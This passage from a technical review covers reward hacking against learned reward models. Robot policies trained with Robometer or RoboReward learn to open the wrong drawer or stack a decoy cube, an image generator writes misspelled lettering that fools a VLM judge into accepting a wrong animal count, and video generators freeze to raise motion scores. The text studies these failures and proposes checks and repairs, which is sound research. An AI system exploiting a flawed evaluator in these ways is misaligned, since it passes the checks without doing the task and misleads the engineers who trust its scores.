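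Liang and colleagues were also testing their own model, and their comparison put RoboReward at a disadvantage in two ways. They used the 4B version, whereas Lee and colleagues had used the 8B version in their robot trials. They also applied its score throughout the episode, although Lee and colleagues had designed it to grade an episode once, at the end. A single false 5 at any check could therefore end an attempt early.

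### Learning from pairs of attempts

Robometer is designed around the difficulty of scoring failures. If a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it beside the holder, it is hard to decide how much progress the attempt deserves, but a successful attempt is clearly better. RoboReward needs a score for every training video, so it can't learn from unscored failures. Robometer can learn from them through comparisons, which let Liang and colleagues use about a million videos, including RoboReward's training set.

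In training, the model receives an instruction and two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Both videos have eight frames, so their length gives no clue to their quality. For the first video, the model may also have to predict progress after each frame and whether the task is complete. The progress target for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T. Training minimises the sum of three errors,

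L = L(preference) + L(progress) + L(success).

Liang and colleagues constructed the pairs without collecting new human comparisons. Some pairs consist of a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. Others show two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them. The target progress for the mismatched video is zero throughout, so the model learns to give no credit for skilful work on the wrong task. The remaining pairs set a successful video beside a version that runs partly backwards, so the model learns to lower the score when the robot undoes its work. After training, Robometer can score a single video, so it can be used as a reward.

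Robometer processes both videos together before choosing between them, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model scores each attempt on its own. Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches on new videos from three universities, measuring how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, was 0.64 for Robometer and 0.33 for a version trained with separate scores.

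On the same videos, τ was 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data reached 0.55, so more varied data probably explains more of Robometer's lead than the training method does. RoboReward's five-point scale also puts it at a disadvantage because it produces more ties, which add nothing to τ. Still, RoboReward did much better than GPT-5 mini, which scored 0.19 when Liang and colleagues asked it to estimate progress from shuffled frames. RoboReward had therefore learned something that carried over to failures outside its data pipeline.

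RoboReward 8B has a clearly lower error than the 4B version on RoboRewardBench, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, but it ranks attempts no better on Liang and colleagues' videos. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboRewardBench's five coarse labels and its focus on the end of the episode.

The Robometer paper's ablation shows how much the choice of test matters. A version trained only to predict progress had a τ of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. On successful videos, however, the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time was 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94, so testing only on successes would have shown almost no difference between the three versions.

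## CriticHack: a reward that passes the usual checks and still misleads

Liang and colleagues presented Robometer as a more reliable reward than RoboReward, which often gave its top score when a robot handled the wrong object. Luo and colleagues then found the same fault in Robometer, in experiments they call CriticHack. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer's score as the reward. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the arm opened the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points. When they used the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer as the reward, only the success rate rose.

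Engineers commonly trust a reward model if it scores successes above failures in recorded attempts and the policy succeeds more often as training goes on. Robometer passed both checks.

### The drawer experiment

The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. Luo and colleagues call an attempt a *wrong-object failure* if the arm fails at this and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The remaining failures mostly achieve very little. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so these labels don't depend on any model's judgement.

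The starting policy was a *diffusion policy*, which turns random numbers into a short sequence of movements by refining them in several steps. It had learned from demonstrations and had never trained against a learned reward. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 88 times (17.2%), opened the wrong drawer 72 times (14.1%) and failed in some other way 352 times. Luo and colleagues trained all 252 million parameters of the refining network with PPO, in 40 rounds of 126 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight camera images and the instruction, and the reward was its estimated probability of success in the last image. In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

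The table gives the changes in percentage points with 95% intervals, which account for variation between training runs and between test attempts. If an interval extends slightly further on one side, the table gives the larger distance.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, final score | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer, original recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
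| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

With Robometer's final score as the reward, wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 ± 3.8 points more than in the control runs. They rose by at least 9.2 points in all five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 in the five control runs. If the reward made no difference, the probability of the two groups separating completely would be 0.008 (2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five). In three further runs with each reward, the failures rose by at least 7.4 points with Robometer and by at most 3.9 in the control runs.

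The rise in success also overstates how well Robometer did, because an attempt counts as a success even if the arm opens both drawers. Over all eight Robometer runs, successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, and successes that also opened it rose by 5.1. In the control runs, they rose by 10.8 and 3.7 points respectively.

RoboReward, from Lee and colleagues, produced the same pattern, as did the recipe that Liang and colleagues recommend for Robometer. That recipe rewards predicted progress at every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate collection of drawer attempts, that threshold would have accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

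Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different scene arrangement and a second starting policy, which made the test less clean because this policy had already trained against both RoboReward and Robometer. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. The change in wrong-object failures was 5.3 ± 2.8 points higher than in the matching control runs. Comparing attempts with the same random seed before and after training shows that Robometer mainly turned useless attempts into purposeful ones, some of them aimed at the wrong drawer. Across five runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from successes to wrong-object failures, while 50 changed from wrong-object failures to successes.

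### Trials on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm without further training. They tested the starting policy, three policies trained with Robometer and three control policies. Each trained policy had 40 trials, and the starting policy had 120. They randomized the order of the policies within each round, so a gradual change in the equipment would have affected all the policies alike.

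| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than the control policies, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. Luo and colleagues chose this comparison before the first trial. Robometer's success rate was 6.7 points higher than the starting policy's, but the interval runs from −2.5 to 15.9, so success may not have improved.

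The physical scene was a full-scale copy of the simulated one, with the same cabinet, camera positions and initial drawer openings. The trials therefore show that the behaviour carries over from simulation to real hardware, but they don't show how often it would appear with other furniture or tasks.

### How the average accuracy hid the fault

AUROC, a common measure of a reward model's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which most engineers would consider good. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, with an interval of 0.449 to 0.626, which includes chance.

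Both numbers can be right because the overall figure is a weighted average. Let λ be the share of failures that involve the wrong object. A randomly chosen failure is then a wrong-object failure with probability λ and another kind of failure with probability 1 − λ, so

AUROC = λ · A(wrong object) + (1 − λ) · A(other),

where each A compares successes with one kind of failure. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures among 424 failures, which makes λ about 0.17. Robometer separated successes from other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so the overall figure is

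0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, and only 0.93 if every one had scored below. Most of the AUROC reflects how well Robometer recognises an arm that has achieved nothing, which is the easiest part of the task.

The masking was worse with the second starting policy. Luo and colleagues pooled 20,992 attempts by that policy and policies trained from it. Successes scored above wrong-object failures only 37% of the time, yet the overall AUROC was 0.813. The arm had opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts.

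### A score that ignores which drawer

Robometer could have made this mistake because the two drawers were hard to tell apart in the camera images. To test this, Luo and colleagues kept the images of 3,584 attempts fixed and changed only the instruction. The table gives Robometer's average scores.

| Instruction | Successes (middle drawer opened) | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer opened) |
|---|---|---|
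| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's score drops sharply when the instruction describes a different activity, so it does use the text. But when the instruction is to open the top drawer, it still gives higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. RoboReward 8B made the same error, with scores of 4.91 and 4.83 out of 5.

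Subtracting an attempt's score for the wrong instruction from its score for the right one does not cancel the error. In the table's averages, the difference is −0.068 for successes and +0.017 for wrong-object failures, so the corrected reward would favour the wrong drawer.

Robometer's training on mismatched videos and instructions was supposed to prevent this. Liang and colleagues also included a dataset in which many scenes contain several similar objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray. But if most mismatched videos show a quite different activity from the one in the instruction, a model can usually spot the mismatch without working out which of two drawers the instruction means.

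Luo and colleagues recommend training on more examples in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*. They edit videos of successful attempts so that the robot appears to handle the wrong object or the target appears to be something else, and they train the reward model to assign negative progress to these videos. A robot trained with their rewards completed 71 of 80 insertions, but they did not measure whether wrong-object failures increased during training.

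A model can score differently worded versions of an instruction consistently and still overlook the word "middle" in all of them. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this consistency on 2,390 real robot attempts with 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. Rewording an instruction could change a general VLM's judgement of the same attempt from failure to success, while specialised reward models were much more stable.

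### Why both outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with the exponential tilt, which multiplies each rollout's initial probability by exp(r/β). The number 1/β is the strength of the tilt. When it is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the share of an outcome c changes by a factor of about

1 + (average score of c − average score of all rollouts) / β.

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average rollout. Shapira and colleagues had derived the same condition for sycophancy in language models. Wrong-object failures can become more common even if they score below successes, as long as they outscore the starting policy's typical attempt, in which the arm here achieved almost nothing.

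On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all rollouts together 0.32. The other failures must then have averaged (0.32 − 0.172 × 0.64 − 0.141 × 0.61) / 0.687, or about 0.18. As a simplification, suppose that every rollout scores exactly the average for its kind. A tilt strength of 2 then gives:

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | exp(2 × score) | Share × factor | Share after tilt | Measured after training |
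|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% | 48% |

The products add up to 2.08, and dividing each by that sum gives the shares after the tilt. These shares match the measured ones closely partly because of the choice of 2, which is an illustrative value and not a property of the training runs. But at any modest strength, success and wrong-object failures grow by similar factors because their scores are so close.

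Luo and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using the individual scores of all 512 initial attempts and setting the tilt strength so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Over all eight runs, the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the formula underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures by 3 points. The formula only reweights the initial attempts, so it can't account for behaviour that the policy develops during training.

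### When success starts to fall

Stronger optimisation can take the policy past this stage. An outcome becomes more frequent only while it scores above the policy's current average, and that average rises as the useless attempts disappear. Once they are gone, successes can become more frequent only if wrong-object failures become less frequent, and vice versa.

The two starting policies differ at this point. With the first, successes have a slightly higher average score. With the second, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.70, successes 0.63 and all rollouts 0.34. Repeating the simplified calculation at greater strengths gives these shares:

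| Tilt strength 1/β | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% | 45% | 46% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 25% | 75% |

With the second policy, the success rate rises to about 45% and then falls as wrong-object failures replace successes, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. At these strengths, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages, so the lower rows are an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast of a training run.

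Luo and colleagues produced the fall in a more restricted experiment. They kept the diffusion policy fixed and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 sets of starting noise. A selector can quickly learn to choose only the few sets with the highest scores. They trained the selector twice with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares attempts within small groups. Success fell from 12 to 4 of 64 attempts in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, although the second fall was within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. The same kind of selector reached 54 and 58 successes when trained with the true reward, so it could learn the task.

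Luo and colleagues trained 20 such selectors across two tasks, using Robometer or LIV, an image–text similarity model, as the reward. Wrong-object failures rose clearly in 11 of them. The tilt's predicted changes closely matched the measured ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. However, the researchers set the tilt strength from the reward each selector had gained in training, so these predictions were not forecasts.

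Stopping early doesn't solve the problem either. At four points during ordinary training with Robometer, the second starting policy's success rate had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, while its rate of wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Both increases grew steadily with the KL divergence from the starting policy, so a KL penalty that kept the policy closer to its start would have reduced the gain in success along with the added failures.

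### Predicting the outcome for stacked cubes

Luo and colleagues used their explanation to make predictions about another task, because an explanation fitted to finished experiments is easy to overrate. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either almost the same red or clearly blue. The robot had stacked the target in half of the demonstrations and the decoy in the other half, so the policy had learned to choose a cube mainly by its position.

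This changes which outcomes the wrong action can replace. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other attempt. Here, a policy biased toward the lower position stacks whichever cube is there, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target. The prediction depends on which position earns the higher score.

When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer scored a stack 0.15 to 0.18 higher if the cube came from the lower position rather than the upper one. Using the correct cube instead of the decoy added only 0.03 to 0.06. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks when the near-red decoy was in the lower position and the target in the upper one, but not when the two cubes were swapped.

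In a third arrangement, the target stayed in the upper position, and the decoy was near-red in half of the attempts and blue in the rest. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy used the same position preference for both colours, so the combined scores favoured the upper position, and Luo and colleagues predicted no increase.

All three predictions held. With the near-red decoy in the lower position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In both other arrangements, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success rose to 88% and 84%. Training on the simulator's record of success eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements. The same reward model, task and training method gave opposite results depending on where two cubes were placed, and nobody could have learned this from a single accuracy figure for Robometer.

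### A check before training

The condition for growth involves only the starting policy's attempts, so an engineer can test it before training begins. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

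The comparison is with the average of all attempts for the drawer and with correct stacks for the cubes. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for the check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The table shows how the check performed, and its last column gives the change in wrong-object failures relative to training on the true reward, in percentage points.

| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Extra wrong-object failures |
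|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | +9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer's original recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | +9.7 |
| Drawer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | +5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 0.0 |
| Cubes, near-red decoy in lower position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | +68.8 |
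| Cubes, near-red decoy in upper position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 0.0 |
| Cubes, near-red or blue decoy in lower position | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 0.0 |
| Cubes, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 0.0 |

The check's prediction was right in all nine studies. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training, all except the two for Robometer's final score on the drawer task, one for each starting policy. They also applied the check to videos of the physical robot's starting policy. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 there, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged a problem there too.

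Even if the studies were independent, nine correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 66%. The studies are not independent, since they come from one team, cover only two tasks, and in several cases share a starting policy. The paper is also a preprint, and its results have not yet been peer-reviewed or replicated by other groups.

The gap is a poor predictor of the effect's size. The second starting policy had the largest gap among the drawer studies, 0.36, and the smallest increase among those the check flagged. The check indicates only whether wrong-object failures are likely to grow.

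The check also depends on choosing the right comparison. If Luo and colleagues had compared wrong stacks with all attempts, as they did for the drawer, the check would have flagged every arrangement of the cubes under the original Robometer reward, two of them wrongly. They avoided this because they knew that the policy chose cubes by position. An engineer with a new policy would first have to find out which behaviours it trades off against each other.

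The need for labels is another drawback. A simulator can supply them automatically, but for a physical robot a person has to watch every video. The engineer must also think of the wrong-object category in advance. If the labels had only distinguished success from failure, the 72 attempts at the wrong drawer would have been grouped with the other 352 failures. And if the starting policy never makes a particular mistake, the comparison can't include a score for it.

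### Putting the other objects back

The labels can also help correct a reward that the check has flagged. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on outcomes from the simulator and used its estimate of success as the reward for the second starting policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. But the classifier worked for only one task and needed labelled attempts, which learned rewards are meant to make unnecessary.

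Their other repair needs no outcome labels. After each attempt, they copy the simulator's state at each of the eight moments shown in Robometer's images. In each copy, they return every object that the instruction does not name to its initial position, leave the robot and the named object where they were, and redraw the image. Robometer then scores the new images. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show it reaching towards a drawer that never moved, so the attempt earns little.

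The repair reduced the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Over three training runs, the success rate rose by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, almost the same as with the simulator's measurement. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had increased wrong stacks to 69%, training on the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%.

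Policies trained with the repaired reward also made fewer mistakes on the physical robot. They opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with the original Robometer reward, and succeeded about as often. The trials with the repaired reward took place after those with the original reward instead of alternating with them, so a change in the equipment could have affected the comparison.

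Luo and colleagues ran two control experiments that help explain the improvement. In the first, they redrew the images without moving anything back, to rule out an effect of redrawing alone. Wrong-object failures still grew on both tasks. In the second, they used a simpler rule that gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, training with this rule reduced success from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least 1 mm.

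The repair requires a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can restore each recorded moment. Engineers can't apply it directly to video from a physical robot, but they can train a policy with it in simulation and then move the policy to a physical robot, as here. The repair also corrects only the credit for moving the wrong objects. Robometer never receives an image of the displaced objects, so an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the right drawer would lose no reward.

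## Image generators scored by vision-language models

An image generator controls every pixel that the judge receives, whereas a robot arm can change its score only by moving things in front of a camera. In a 2023 experiment, a generator that was supposed to draw a certain number of animals drew the wrong number and wrote text resembling the correct number above them, and the judge accepted the image. Reward models have improved since then, but training against them can still make images less realistic and varied, and can leave generated videos with almost no movement.

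### Denoising steps as actions

Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in a few dozen small steps, guided by a prompt that describes the picture. Ordinary training teaches the network to remove noise added to existing images, but does not assess whether a finished picture fits its prompt.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used a vision-language model's assessment as a reward by treating each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. Each rollout has fifty steps, and the reward is given only after the image is finished.

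This makes the necessary probabilities easy to compute. The same picture can emerge from countless sequences of noisy images, and nobody can add up the probabilities of them all. For a single sequence, however, each step has a simple formula. The network predicts an average next image μ, and the program adds random noise with a known variance σ², so the next image x′ has the log-probability

log p(x′) = −|x′ − μ|² / (2σ²) + constant.

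Summing over all 50 steps gives the log-probability of the rollout. The update moves each μ towards the x′ that followed it if the picture scores above average, and away from it otherwise. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round and adjusted the scores separately for each prompt, so each image was compared only with others for the same prompt.

Any program that turns an image into a number can supply the reward. Black and colleagues tried compressed file size, a network trained on 176,000 human ratings of images, and LLaVA, an open VLM. They asked LLaVA what was happening in each image and used BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, to check how much of the prompt its description covered. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, and training made the images match them much better. Nearly all the images also turned into cartoons, which the reward did not explicitly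 require. Black and colleagues suggest this happened because animals washing dishes appear more often in illustrations than in photographs, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

### Six turtles in writing

The generator exploited the judge when the prompts had the form "n animals". One image for a prompt asking for six turtles showed eight, under the words "sixx ttutttas". The reward compared the prompt with LLaVA's description of the image, so any image that led LLaVA to write "six turtles" earned the reward, however many turtles it showed.

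Lettering can have this effect because VLMs tend to treat words in a picture as evidence of what it shows. This is usually sensible, since a shop with a "bakery" sign is probably a bakery. *QuISE* (2026) cites earlier research in which CLIP classified an object by its misleading label instead of its appearance, and links this to an overlap between written and visual concepts in CLIP's image network. More recent studies have used misleading labels against VLMs that generate text.

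General VLMs also judged that robots had succeeded when they had not, sometimes because the gripper hid the object. In a finished image, everything relevant is visible, and a person can count the turtles in a few seconds. But the generator can place words, colours and textures anywhere, including patterns that no camera would record. The fix that Luo and colleagues used for the drawers doesn't work here either, because a generated image has no simulated scene in which to put objects back.

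Other rewards failed in different ways. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for having large compressed files, the images eventually turned into noise, which is hard to compress. When they trained on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, with the prompt "four wolves in the park", a separate aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images, though not severely. They dealt with such problems by inspecting saved versions of the generator and choosing the last one before the images deteriorated. They gave the turtles as an example and did not report how often that failure happened. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now several generations old.

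### Current reward models and their side effects

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) sorts current rewards into three groups. Preference models such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward predict which pictures people would choose. Object detectors check whether the requested things are present. VLMs answer questions about the image or score it. According to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), HPSv2 was trained on comparisons among about 434,000 images, and PickScore on choices made by users of an image-generation web application.

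Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens rather than by denoising, on one reward from each group. HPS led to garish colours. The detector and the VLM led to simple scenes centred on one object. Every reward also produced malformed pictures, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or a human body merging into a bear's head.

To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, one with such an artefact and one without, and recorded how often each reward model scored the clean image higher, counting a tie as half.

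| Reward model | Clean image preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| UnifiedReward (VLM) | 65% | 92 |
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 58% | 143 |
| ORM (VLM) | 56% | 149 |
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% | 0 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 39% | 0 |

Guessing would score 50%, give or take about 7 points in a sample this size. HPS was therefore no better than guessing, and the last two models usually scored the malformed image higher. The detector usually gave both images the same score, since a racket with a bent frame still counts as a racket. Such a reward does not stop artefacts from spreading if they accompany something it rewards.

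Training on a learned reward can still improve images. In *Z-Reward* (2026), professional annotators compared pictures without knowing which model had produced them, and their net preference for the reward-trained model was 41.3%. Human checks are often much less thorough. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the only judge was one of the paper's authors, who compared images for 30 prompts.

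### Higher scores and worse pictures

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured how far the training reward diverges from other metrics. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GRPO with one of two rewards. GenEval uses a detector to check whether the objects in the image match the prompt in number, colour and position. The other reward uses text-recognition software (OCR) to check whether the image contains the requested words. They then scored the images with metrics left out of the reward, including HPSv3 (a newer preference model) and the average difference between images for the same prompt (listed below as variety).

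| Training | GenEval | OCR | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.64 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO method | 0.95 | 0.68 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.52 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| OCR, KL penalty | 0.64 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| OCR, GARDO method | 0.65 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

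Without a penalty, training on GenEval raised the detector's score by half, while HPSv3 fell by 31% and variety by 29%. The pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Much of the gain in GenEval probably came from drawing the requested objects more reliably, because CLIP's measure of the match between image and prompt also rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4.

Training with OCR as the reward also made the generator worse at placing objects. *GDRO* (2026) describes lettering that grew until it dominated the image, because large letters are easier for OCR software to read. Part of the noise may come from the training method. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which too much randomness in the denoising steps left grain in the pictures, which reward models may score as fine texture.

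HPSv3 is itself a learned model, but the fall in its score agrees with human preferences in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025). That paper replaced fixed rewards with one that keeps learning to tell generated images from reference images. Images from models trained with the new reward won 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics against those from models trained with an OCR reward, and 70% on image quality against those from models trained with PickScore.

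### Videos that stop moving

Movement is difficult for a video generator, and a still picture avoids any mistakes in it. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), a widely used reward model gave frozen videos a higher average score for motion quality (−0.13) than videos with genuine motion (−0.65). In 98% of cases, it gave its highest score to a version with reduced motion. The 25 people who compared such videos rejected the versions with suppressed motion.

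*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect during training. Its reward model scores videos in the generator's compressed internal format, so samples don't have to be turned into pixels. Training also uses the reward model's gradient, which indicates how to change each number in that format to raise the score. This lets the generator exploit the reward model's errors much faster than it could by trial and error. With the reward model fixed and no other restraint, the videos blurred after about 15 updates and collapsed by the hundredth.

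Continued training on real videos slowed the decline but didn't stop it:

| Updates | Reward | Amount of motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The last column rises because a subject that hardly moves also hardly changes. An engineer who checked only that column would have concluded that the videos were improving. The exact timing is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives 67.1 for motion and 60.0 for image quality after 500 updates with a fixed reward.

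### What a KL penalty costs

In He and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty preserved quality and variety but held GenEval to 0.81, compared with 0.95 without it. The penalised runs also omitted a scaling step, but omitting it alone made little difference. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), however, the generator reached 0.95 on GenEval with or without the penalty, and PickScore ended at 22.4 with the penalty and 21.2 without. He and colleagues compared their runs after 2,000 steps, so the penalty may mainly slow training. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a moderate penalty improved the final score on a newer version of GenEval when training combined four rewards.

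*Flow-GRPO* found that with PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty did not reduce image quality, but variety collapsed. The paper suggests that the quality measures overlap with PickScore. If so, they would be poor at revealing PickScore's errors.

He and colleagues' own method, GARDO, applies the penalty only to suspicious images. For each image, it computes

U = w(training reward) − average of w(two other reward models),

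where w is the share of the other images in the batch that score lower. An image that beats 90% of the batch on OCR but only 30% and 20% on the other two models has U = 0.65. Penalising the 10% of images with the highest U was enough to keep most of the quality while the training reward rose almost as fast as without a penalty. GARDO also adds reward for good images that differ from the rest of their group, which explains much of the gain in variety.

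GARDO needs two more reward models, and it fails if they share the training reward's mistake. The GARDO paper also used these two models to evaluate the results, so HPSv3 is a fairer test. After training on GenEval, the HPSv3 score was still below its starting value. GARDO periodically replaces the original generator in the penalty with the current one. This lets the generator keep improving, but the penalty no longer limits its total distance from the original.

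### Adding rewards and counting with detectors

Combining rewards slows training and does not correct errors that the rewards share. When He and colleagues gave OCR 80% of the weight and two preference models 10% each, the OCR score rose much more slowly. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the detector and still got oversaturated, malformed pictures.

A reward aimed at a known fault works better. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to tune a prompt that asks a VLM whether a picture contains artefacts. It preferred the clean image in 80% of their pairs. They then added it to HPS in training a Janus-Pro model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the results:

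| Reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.416 |
| HPS and artefact check | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.426 |

The check more than reversed the loss of realism but also removed most of the gain in aesthetics, some of which had come from exaggerated colours. Developers of large generators use similar checks. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text, and uses a VLM to penalise it. For faults that are a matter of degree, such as excessive photorealism, the VLM compares the picture with an additional one from the original generator. Someone has to notice each fault before writing a check for it.

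When counting objects, a detector avoids the turtle problem because it has to locate each animal. He et al. trained a generator on prompts for one to nine objects, and without a penalty the share of correct counts rose from 28% to 77%. For ten objects, a number absent from the training prompts, the share rose from 1% to 28% without a penalty and to 38% with GARDO. Asking a VLM directly is less dependable. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a VLM's direct answers matched people's on only 68.4% of 117 questions that required evidence from particular parts of the image.

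Detectors are also fast. *NegT2IBench* (2026) reports 0.78 seconds per image for its detector-based check, while asking a VLM about each object takes longer as the number of objects grows. But *Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that GenEval favours simple, unambiguous pictures. An ageing detector can also reject good images. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval's detector had failed and judged 190 of them correct. Training on such a detector would penalise many good images, perhaps for detail or style that it can't handle.

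### Retraining the reward model as the generator changes

Su and colleagues' remedy, CoRe, updates the reward model ten times before each update of the generator, using newly generated videos each time. The reward model learns to score a good real video above the generator's latest one and above a poor real video, for example one with little motion. Without the poor examples, it could succeed just by telling real videos from generated ones, without learning anything about quality. The real videos are already labelled good or poor, so nobody has to label the new videos.

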